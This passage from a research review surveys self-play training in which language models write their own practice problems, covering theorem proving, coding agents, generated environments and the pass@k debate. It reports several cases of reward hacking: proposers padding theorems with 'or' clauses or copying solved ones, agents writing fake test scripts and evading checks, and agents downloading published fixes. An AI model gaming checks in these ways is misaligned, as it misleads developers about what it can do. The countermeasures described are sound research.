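$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

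$R_0$ is the starting share and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set when and how quickly the curve rises. Bailey and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 67.1% for SGS, which they report as 7% higher than the best baseline's. SGS passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on extrapolating its own curve.

The baseline failed to prove 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million generations. SGS proved almost 10% of these, or about 130, in 8 million. Some of that difference could be luck, because the researchers chose the 1,346 based on one baseline run, and a second run would probably have proved a few of them. But SGS made steady progress on them from the start, which luck alone is unlikely to explain.

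After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. This is impressive for a small model, but it had practised on the same theorems for many rounds.

### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with parts of SGS missing or changed:

| Version | Theorems solved | Problems the proposer wrote |
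|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% | Similar in length and form to the targets |
| No guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% | Long conclusions joined by "or" |
| Frozen proposer, no guide | Fewer than without the guide, more than the baseline | Soon too easy for the solver |
| No target in the prompt, no guide | No more than the baseline | Suitably difficult but useless for the targets |
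| Solver trained with CISPO | About the same as CISPO without a proposer | Almost always solved or almost never solved |

Putting the target problem in the proposer's prompt made the biggest difference. Without it, the proposer wrote plenty of theorems that the solver sometimes proved, but practising on them didn't help with the targets. Even a frozen proposer given the targets did better than a trained one without them. The version without targets had the same difficulty reward as the version without a guide, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that aiming at real problems matters.

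The guide had a smaller effect on the number of theorems solved. The estimated ceilings with and without it differed by 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1 points by which the estimate varied when Bailey and colleagues randomly dropped half the data, although full SGS was ahead throughout the run. The guide affected the generated problems much more. Without it, the share with an "or" in the conclusion rose from under 10% to over 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

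The proposer can easily earn a difficulty reward by writing long "or" statements. To prove "A or B or C or D", the solver needs to prove only one of the four, but it has to work out which. The proposer can therefore make a theorem harder by adding false or irrelevant alternatives, and the solver learns only how to search through them. The guide is explicitly instructed to penalize such statements, so it isn't surprising that they stayed rare in the full system.

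The frozen proposer failed for a different reason. As the solver improved, fewer of the proposer's theorems were still suitable for training, until the system hardly differed from ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also uses a frozen model to write variations of a problem.

CISPO is a training method that, like GRPO, compares rollouts on the same problem. It made the solver write nearly the same proof each time, so most theorems had a solve rate close to 0 or 1. The proposer gets no reward for theorems that are never or nearly always solved, so it stopped learning. The method SGS normally uses to train the solver kept its proofs more varied. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

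For each of the last 300 targets that SGS solved, more of the theorems written for that target became suitable for training as the solver got closer to proving it. This would happen if those theorems were helping the solver reach the target, but also if the solver were improving at that kind of mathematics for other reasons.

### Stepping stones in programming

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. The researchers started with 601 LiveCodeBench problems and kept 146 that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never solved in 100 attempts, before training or at any saved point in three reinforcement-learning runs. They also removed problems that an Absolute Zero model or one further training run could solve.

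The proposer receives one of these targets and writes an easier version, which must have a solve rate between 0.3 and 0.7. It then writes a harder version of the easier problem without access to the target, which is meant to stop it from copying the target's surface details. This version must have a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.5. The solver trains on both problems, and the proposer's reward depends only on their solve rates.

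In one target problem, some cells of a grid contain magnets. A man in iron armour can step onto a cell next to a magnet but can't leave it, and the task is to find the largest number of cells he can reach from any starting point. The easier version asks for the largest connected open area in a maze. The harder version allows diagonal connections and mentions "additional complex patterns of walls". Both involve exploring a grid, but neither includes cells that trap whoever enters them, which is the main difficulty of the target. Jana and colleagues say that models often borrow a problem's story instead of its underlying idea, and add constraints when asked to make a problem harder.

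The system still did better than unguided practice on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and the real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

At pass@20, GASP solved about five more problems than Absolute Zero and roughly matched training on the real problems. Jana and colleagues used the same test to choose the best saved model from each of their runs, so the scores are probably a little high.

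Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once in 100 attempts. It often solved a target at one point in training and failed it at the next, so it had not mastered them. Writing one medium-difficulty problem for each target also led to 11 solved targets, while writing only hard ones led to 2. The gains on the targets seem to come from the medium problems, though the two-step version did better on the newer problems.

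### Copying the target

A proposer shown a real problem can copy it. Sundaram and colleagues kept example problems out of SOAR's prompt partly because the proposer often copied them in early tests. In SGS, a copy of an unsolved target earns no reward, because the solver fails it every time.

This protection disappears if the proposer starts from solved problems. *CompassPlay* also includes an experiment with SGS's 3,323 theorems, but its proposer saw theorems that the solver had already proved, and its reward used each theorem's proof as the reference. The proof of a copied theorem matches the reference, so copying earned a high reward. After 39 rounds, 77.5% of the eligible new theorems were the old ones with different names. Lowering the reward for theorems that shared text with the original cut this to 1%.

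With that correction, the improvement over a plain difficulty reward was mostly in speed. The method needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as the difficulty reward had yielded after 150 rounds. After 150 rounds of its own, it had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, in one run of each.

### Cost, targets and human judgement

SOAR, SGS and GASP connect the proposer to its targets differently, and they also measure success differently:

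| | SOAR | SGS | GASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proposer sees | A fixed prompt | An unsolved theorem | An unsolved programming problem, then its own easier version |
| What earns a reward | The solver's improvement on the targets | Difficulty, relevance and clarity | Difficulty within a set range |
| Source of answers | The proposer | Lean | A Python interpreter |
| Main test | Other hard problems | The targets themselves | Newer problems |

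SGS's main result is the number of targets it eventually solved. That is the right measure for someone who wants those particular theorems proved, but it doesn't show how well the solver would do on new ones. SOAR's and GASP's tests on unfamiliar problems are better evidence of general improvement.

All these systems need people to supply a suitable set of targets. If the targets are far too hard, ten steps of practice won't change the solver's score, so SOAR's proposer gets no reward, whatever it writes. If they are too easy, the solver soon masters them. Jana and colleagues suggest replacing targets as the solver improves, but they kept theirs fixed.

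SGS also depends on people to define a good problem. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's instructions during a long test run by reading the generated theorems and telling the guide to penalize the flaws they found. In a longer run, the proposer could generate theorems with flaws they hadn't anticipated, and another subject would need different instructions. The guide needed 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to learn the right output format, which it had previously produced only 55% of the time.

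The guide did not learn during the run, and Bailey and colleagues doubt that a fixed guide would be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training it to recognize theorems the solver practised on shortly before proving a target. That would combine SGS's judge with SOAR's idea of rewarding measured progress, and might take less compute than training 16 copies of the solver at every step.

The computing required is still a serious obstacle. *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiment used 4,652 GPU-hours for 150 rounds with the plain difficulty reward, on a 7-billion-parameter model. SOAR's model had 3 billion parameters, and neither SOAR nor SGS has results for larger ones. Bailey and colleagues expect SGS to work better with larger models because a larger proposer should write better problems, but a larger solver would also need harder targets and more computing for every attempt.

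## Does the method work for large models and software agents?

Developers now train very large models partly on tasks written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model, and these tasks can be hard enough to be useful. There is much less evidence that a large model improves when it learns to write its own problems. The largest model in controlled tests of this had 32 billion parameters. MagicBeanStalk raised the scores of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek v4 Flash, but it used problems written by stronger models. The model that taught itself with BenchEvolver had only 20 billion parameters.

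Most of the work on large models concerns agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands or calling other software and reading the output. A practice task for an agent needs an environment (the files, data and tools the agent works with) and a program that checks the result.

### Tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI lists about 85,000 agent tasks that it used for reinforcement learning. Models wrote the requests for 50,275 search tasks and 4,417 "general" tasks. The rest, which involve writing or running code, came from existing sources. Only the general tasks also have generated environments. An agent builds them like this:

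1. It receives a category, such as planning a trip, and fills a database with relevant information from the internet or its own writing.
2. It writes tools for using the database, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves the task, and a program that checks answers. The solving program can reach the data only through the tools, just as the solver will. If the check rejects its answer, the agent corrects one of the two programs.
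4. It makes the task harder in several steps, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

In DeepSeek-AI's example, the solver must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. The solver has to search a huge number of combinations, but the program can check a finished plan with a few lookups.

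DeepSeek-AI kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. It then tried 50 of the general tasks on several leading models of late 2025:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 82% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental predecessor of the final model, wrote these tasks itself. A model can therefore write valid tasks that it usually fails, probably because it builds the solution along with the task and can test both as it goes. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty. The model solved 26% of them within four attempts, but it would have solved about 40% if every task had the same 12% solve rate.

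This kind of pipeline can easily make tasks too hard. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a system that extended command-line tasks over 15 rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first round's tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of the last round's. If the last round's tasks were all equally hard, fewer than one in ten groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro could learn little from those tasks.

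DeepSeek-AI also tested whether practice on generated tasks helps on other tasks. It took a version of V3.2 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it only on the generated general tasks. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, did no better on those benchmarks than the starting model. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the generated tasks that search and coding tasks didn't provide. It doesn't show that the generated tasks were better than human-written tasks of the same kind, because DeepSeek-AI didn't compare the two.

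### One model that plants and repairs bugs

A comparison with human tasks comes from Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They used Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, at a stage before its reinforcement learning. The same weights serve as proposer and solver, and the problems are bugs in real software projects. One cycle works like this:

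1. The proposer receives a working copy of a project, with no information about its tests. It explores the code and works out how to run them.
2. It writes a change that breaks the software and a second change that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. It also writes scripts for running the tests and reading the results.
3. A gate runs everything. Enough tests must pass before the bug goes in and fail afterwards, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. The gate also restores each changed file in turn and rejects the bug unless every restoration repairs at least one test.
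4. The solver receives the broken project with its version history erased, since the history would reveal the answer. In place of a written description of the bug, it sees the tests that the proposer removed.
5. The solver attempts a repair. The system puts the original tests back and runs them, and the solver earns 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.
6. Some failed repairs become new problems, in which the solver has to fix the original bug along with its own mistakes. This happens only once per bug.

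The proposer's reward is an adaptation of Absolute Zero's. With solve rate $p$, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the gate} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.775, and one that it fixes seven times earns −0.575.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. As a baseline, Wei and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same projects with the same settings, but gave it human-written issue descriptions and the matching tests. The self-taught model stayed ahead of this copy throughout training. This lead is impressive because both benchmarks describe their bugs in ordinary language, which only the baseline had trained on. But the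 proposer could keep making new bugs in each project, while the baseline had a fixed set of issues, so the lead may reflect the number and variety of the generated bugs more than their quality.

The proposer's instructions made a clear difference. When told only to introduce a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a starting value from 0 to 1. Telling it to delete large pieces of code worked better, because the solver then had to work out what was missing and rebuild it. Combining these deletions with reversals of old changes from the project's history worked best. The method therefore benefited from a record of what human programmers had fixed or added, even though nobody labelled any training problems.

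Including the solve rate in the reward made surprisingly little difference. A proposer that received 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one did almost as well as one with the full reward. Wei and colleagues suspect that the proposer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that their planning problems worked better when the reward was based on a problem's structure, such as how many constraints share variables, rather than on the solve rate.

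Continuing to write new bugs did help. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than the full system, much as theorem provers did with a frozen proposer. Later systems adapt tasks to the solver in other ways. *SWE-growth* (2026) builds new bugs from tasks that the solver failed in the previous round. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter agent, has a model write coding tasks during training and keeps those within a target range of difficulty for the current solver.

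### Writing the whole environment

SPADE combines generated environments like DeepSeek's with a proposer that learns. In the version Liu and colleagues tested most thoroughly, the proposer reads a mathematics or science document and writes a small game as a Python program. The program sets up a starting position, responds to each move and awards points. The proposer also writes a hint, and the solver plays the game with and without the hint.

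The difference between the two average scores makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's win rate, with full marks for a rate between 0.4 and 0.6. In one game about audio, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. The difference is close to zero if a game is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the solver has mastered it, because the hint isn't needed. The proposer could cheat by giving the solution away in the hint. Its instructions forbid revealing the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one hint came close to doing so.

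Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with two fixed collections of environments. One was RLVE, a set of 400 that people had designed, with adjustable difficulty. The same base model wrote the other before training began. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed, model-written | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
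| Fixed, human-designed | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over the human-designed environments grew from 1.6 points with the smallest model to 5.3 with the largest. This is encouraging, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Some of the gap with the largest model arose because the human-designed environments lowered its scores on both mathematics competitions. That model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

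Half of the benchmarks are reasoning puzzles, which are fairly similar to the games. The largest model gained an average of 13.2 points on the puzzles and 2.9 on the mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. SPADE therefore improved performance in other subjects, but by much less than the overall average suggests.

The largest model scored 53.0 when it trained on a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which is 5.3 points below SPADE. But SPADE also had access to its earlier games, so adapting to the solver may not explain the whole difference. Without the documents, the average fell to 53.5, and late in training the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

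In a second set of experiments, the proposer wrote simulated tools and sequences of user requests, much like DeepSeek's general tasks. The largest model gained between 3.6 and 13.9 points on three tool-use benchmarks. Here Liu and colleagues compared SPADE only with other groups' published scores, so it is less clear how much the adaptive environments contributed.

### AlphaProof's practice on a single problem

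The most impressive results come from mathematics, where Lean provides a nearly perfect check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. A version of its Gemini model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, producing multiple translations of each problem. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the model's first translation was right only 60% of the time.

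Errors like these do little harm here because a wrong translation is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn by proving or disproving it. They would be a serious problem with stored answers. The training program gives priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof sometimes solves, and lowers the priority of those it always solves or repeatedly fails to solve. It also allows more computing for each attempt after a failure, so a hard statement gets a more thorough search before its priority falls.

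When AlphaProof can't solve a problem even after a long search, it can train on variants of that problem. Gemini writes simplifications, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems, guided by 791 examples. A simpler program systematically changes the problem's assumptions and conclusion. The most promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of variants of each original problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time.

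The table gives the results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American university competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

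Training on variants solved many problems that search had not, but the last row also used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Increasing the search time 360-fold had added about 11 points on each test. If further search had raised scores at the same rate, 500 TPU-days would have reached about 56% on the IMO problems and 53% on the Putnam. Search may well have stopped helping long before that, and Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more search can't. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computing.

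At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on variants of each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Together with another system for geometry, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42, the first medal-level score by an AI system.

AlphaProof provides evidence about using the method with large amounts of computing, but not with large solvers. Its main training took about 80,000 TPU-days and the translation work another 100,000, but the network that writes the proofs has only 3 billion parameters. Gemini, which is much larger, wrote the problem variants.

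### When the check is weak or missing

Most software can't be checked as reliably as Lean checks proofs. Tests can miss mistakes or reject good solutions, and developers sometimes train on generated tasks without checking the solutions at all. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes both imperfect tests and unchecked solutions. Its models have up to 375 billion parameters.

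One set of tasks comes from pull requests, changes programmers propose to a software project. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b turned each change into an assignment, and an agent based on Qwen3.5-397B attempted it. The K2-Horizon models then learned to imitate 2.3 million of these attempts, though nobody had checked whether they were correct. If the tasks were too hard, the models would have been imitating many wrong solutions.

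The developers therefore adjusted the difficulty through hints. Assignments ranged from a request of one to three sentences to a detailed plan that named the files and functions to change. Small changes got one of the two briefest kinds of description 65% of the time, and large changes got one of the two most detailed kinds equally often. This controlled difficulty only roughly, since a one-line bug can take a long time to find. The developers also didn't think to vary where the projects were stored. Every project was in a folder called "/workspace", and the models learned to look for that folder even when the project was somewhere else, which lowered their pass rate by 40% on tasks that didn't name the folder.

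For reinforcement learning, the developers built separate tasks with tests that must fail before the original programmer's change and pass after it. A Qwen agent wrote the environment and the testing script. In early runs, it often wrote scripts that didn't run real tests and, for example, checked only that certain files existed. The developers added automatic checks for such tricks, but agents got around these, so the developers added a second model to read each script. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the developers trained on the best 38,000.

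A third pipeline produced 9,220 science tasks and had similar trouble. Sometimes the reference solution and the checking program contained the same wrong formula, so the check accepted the reference and rejected every correct answer. The developers now require an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem. Several agents working on the same subject also drifted towards the same few kinds of problem, as R-Zero's proposer did, and the developers stopped this by giving each agent its own subfield.

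Even a sound test can reward the wrong behaviour. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes agents that had to fix an old bug in a public software project and instead downloaded a newer version to copy the published fix. Xiaomi cut off network access and removed leftover files that revealed solutions. It then had another agent look for ways to cheat, and repeated the process until that agent found none. During training, Xiaomi kept checking for cheating and set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed a case.

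### What developers have disclosed

Xiaomi's account is one of the most detailed from a developer of very large models. The larger MiMo-V2.6 model has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. Agents wrote many of the coding tasks used in training, some by turning features of existing programs into new assignments and others by extending a task until it required many connected changes. The training also used real GitHub issues, requests from Xiaomi's employees and tasks from outside suppliers. The generated tasks probably contributed to the gain, but their share of it is unknown.

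*QUEST* (2026) used only synthetic tasks to train a 35-billion-parameter agent that searches for information and writes reports. The agent had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks. This shows that a competitive agent doesn't need human-written tasks, though the result also depends on the other parts of how it was trained.

None of these accounts from developers describes a proposer and solver that learn together in a model larger than Meta's. In DeepSeek's pipeline, an earlier version of the model wrote tasks for a later one, which is close to self-improvement, but DeepSeek-AI doesn't describe rewarding the earlier version for the results. The K2-Horizon models learned from tasks that other companies' models wrote, so their results are more relevant to distillation than to self-improvement. Anthropic's reported discussions about spending on training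 environments show that developers value such tasks, but not who or what would write them.

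## Do self-written problems add new abilities or reinforce old ones?

Most of the evidence fits the view that self-written problems reinforce old abilities. Training mostly makes models more likely to solve problems they could already solve sometimes. A few experiments show models gaining abilities they lacked, but usually with some help from people or stronger models. The clearest exception involves very small models. The two outcomes are easy to confuse because accuracy on a single attempt rises in both cases.

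### Two hypotheses and a test

The reinforcement hypothesis is that training makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach. The new-ability hypothesis is that training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Testing either one requires defining which problems a model can already solve, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Researchers can set a limit, say 1,000 attempts, and treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails them all.

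Pass@1 can't separate the hypotheses. Suppose that a test has 100 problems (the numbers are invented). Before training, the model solves 50 of them half the time, another 30 of them 2% of the time, and the last 20 never. Training could then raise pass@1 by 20 points in very different ways:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 80% |
| Reinforcement: solves the 50 problems 90% of the time | 46% | 80% |
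| New ability: always solves the last 20 | 46% | nearly 100% |
| Reinforcement with losses: solves the 50 problems 92% of the time but never the 30 | 46% | 50% |

Pass@256 distinguishes these cases because a model that solves a problem only 2% of the time already gets almost full credit for it. Making the model more reliable on such a problem therefore adds almost nothing to the score.

Tests with a large k can also miss abilities the model already has. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it will still fail 128 straight attempts about 28% of the time. Out of 100 such problems, about 28 would look unsolvable. If training raised the solve rate to 5%, the model would solve nearly all of them in another 128 attempts, and a researcher might mistake small gains in reliability for 28 new abilities.

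Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, their untrained model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of attempts, and at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning on 24 of them. The same was true for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge.

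### Can a closed loop create information?

A mathematical argument seems to rule out new abilities for any model that learns only from its own output:

1. Everything the solver trains on comes from the starting model and from random sampling.
2. Processing a model's output can't add information about anything outside the model.
3. A model can gain a new ability only by gaining information.
4. So the loop can only make existing abilities more reliable.

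The mathematical part is the data-processing inequality, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives as

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

In a self-training loop, $W$ is what the model should learn about, $X$ is the starting model, $Y$ is the set of problems and answers it produces, and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality is a theorem, so anyone who disputes the argument has to reject one of its other steps.

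Few actual systems are closed in this sense. An interpreter, a proof checker or a comparison with a stored answer marks each rollout as correct or incorrect, which gives the solver information it didn't have. Each mark carries at most one bit, and much less if the result was predictable. At a solve rate of 1%, a mark carries about 0.08 bits on average, and at 0% or 100% it carries none. DeepSeek-AI's run of 10,400 steps marked 512 rollouts per step, so its marks could have carried at most about 0.7 megabytes in total. That is tiny next to the text used in a model's pretraining. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that RLVR mostly selects among things the model has already learned.

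The claim that every new ability requires new information is also doubtful. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet nobody plays well just from reading them. AlphaZero gained its skill by computing, with the rules as its only outside information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* concludes that what AlphaZero produced wasn't information in the sense the inequality covers. A player with unlimited computing power would have gained nothing from the practice, but real players and models have limited computing power, so they can improve by practicing.

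Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply this idea to self-written problems. They try to measure learnable information, the part of some data that a learner with limited size and computing time can turn into reusable structure. Among the predictors $P$ that such a learner could run, they look for the one that minimizes

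$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the predictor's description and the other term is how badly it predicts the data $X$. For the best predictor, $|P|$ is the learnable information, and the remaining error is what still looks random to this learner. A thousand coin flips contain almost no learnable information because no rule predicts them. A thousand zeros contain almost none because a very short rule does. A collection of expert chess games contains a lot.

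Self-written problems can contain learnable information because writing a problem is often much easier than solving it. A model can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, or differentiate a function and ask for the original, as Lai and colleagues' proposer did. It only needs to know the original operation to write such problems, and practising on them teaches it the reverse. If the reverse is far too hard, as with factoring a very large number, the answers look random to the solver and it learns nothing.

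Liu and colleagues estimated the learnable information in Absolute Zero's three kinds of code task. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more of it, and tasks that asked for a program contained more than tasks that asked for an input or output. Over several rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of rising. Liu and colleagues argue that lasting improvement requires it to rise from round to round. For that, they want the proposer and verifier to keep pace with the solver, the model's capacity to grow, and the system to look for new outside material. Requiring this rise seems too strong, because a solver could presumably keep improving on a steady supply of learnable problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable information isn't always useful for the task at hand.

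So the argument leaves room for new abilities in general, but it rules out learning facts that neither the model nor anything it interacts with contains. However much a model practices on self-written problems, it won't learn who won an election held after its training data ended.

### What an interpreter can correct

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested what running code adds. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write short programs and predict their output, and tracked particular mistakes. For example, Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds ties to the nearest even number, but the model usually answered 55. Before training, it made this kind of mistake in 61% of attempts and a mistake about dividing negative numbers in 41%. After training with answers from the interpreter, both rates fell to between 4% and 19%.

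The interpreter couldn't correct a misunderstanding of the question. Chauhan and colleagues taught a copy of the model that "at most 7" means less than 7. When this copy wrote a problem about counting the numbers in a list that are at most 7, its program used the wrong comparison, so running it produced the wrong answer. In one round, this happened in all 431 problems they could check. Training on such problems never raised the share of correct answers above 3%. When a copy without the misreading wrote the programs instead, in effect acting as a teacher, the share reached 23% to 58% after three rounds.

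Even correct answers sometimes had little effect. Another planted misreading, counting positions in a list from zero, appeared in at least 99% of attempts. Almost no rollout matched the correct answer, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from, and in one six-round run the mistake stayed about as common as before.

Some corrections also introduced new mistakes. Models that had learned the right meaning of "at most 7" began to count an 8 when the list contained no 7. By the third round, they overcounted in 18% to 38% of attempts on lists that didn't contain the limit. Only 4 of the 10,924 problems the generators had written used such lists, so almost nothing in training contradicted the faulty rule. Retesting only the original mistakes would have missed this problem.

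Outside information doesn't always add a new ability. The interpreter's output corrected something the model had been getting wrong about Python. But the solver trained only on its own rollouts that matched the interpreter's answer, so the right answer was already among its attempts on those problems. Measured by pass@k, the change would be reinforcement.

### What pass@k shows about ordinary reinforcement learning

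This debate began with models trained on human-written problems. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but their base models overtook them at pass@k as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

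On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect new abilities, so the lack of a similar gain after RLVR is some evidence that RLVR did not add any.

Two pass@k curves can cross on a graph by chance, because estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same rollouts. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-tested nine trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang counted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead of its base model at some k and clearly behind it at a larger k. One model narrowly qualified, but none did after Yang corrected for the number of tests.

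The length limit can also determine the result, because base models hit it more often. Yang compared the trained model DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems and found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. The stricter limits had hidden a real loss, so better measurement doesn't always favour the trained model. On 1,060 competition problems that the models hadn't trained on, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

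Yang also examined individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rose from 11% to 41%, but pass@32 fell from about 98% to 50%.

Training made most hard problems easier, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. Showing it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually didn't lead it to the right answer.

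A falling pass@256 therefore shows that the model lost the ability to solve some problems, but it may still have learned to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found both gains and losses. Some of the apparent gains must be luck, since a model will fail a few problems with tiny solve rates in one set of 256 attempts and solve them in the next. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the final score alongside the number of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model can't. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why studies disagree. Under its assumptions, the base model overtakes the trained model if and only if training makes the model worse at the hardest problems the base model could solve.

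### The same test on self-play models

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* compares two Absolute Zero models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to the coder models they started from. On AIME and two programming benchmarks, the self-taught models scored higher at small k and the coder models scored higher at large k. The difference at large k wasn't statistically significant, so the result there is best read as no change in either direction. This is still some evidence against new abilities, since a large gain would probably have shown up.

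The paper also argues that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its base model. It describes each training step as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives solution $y$ to problem $x$ at step $t$, $w_t$ is larger for rewarded solutions, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A solution with a probability of zero stays at zero. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because a language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero.

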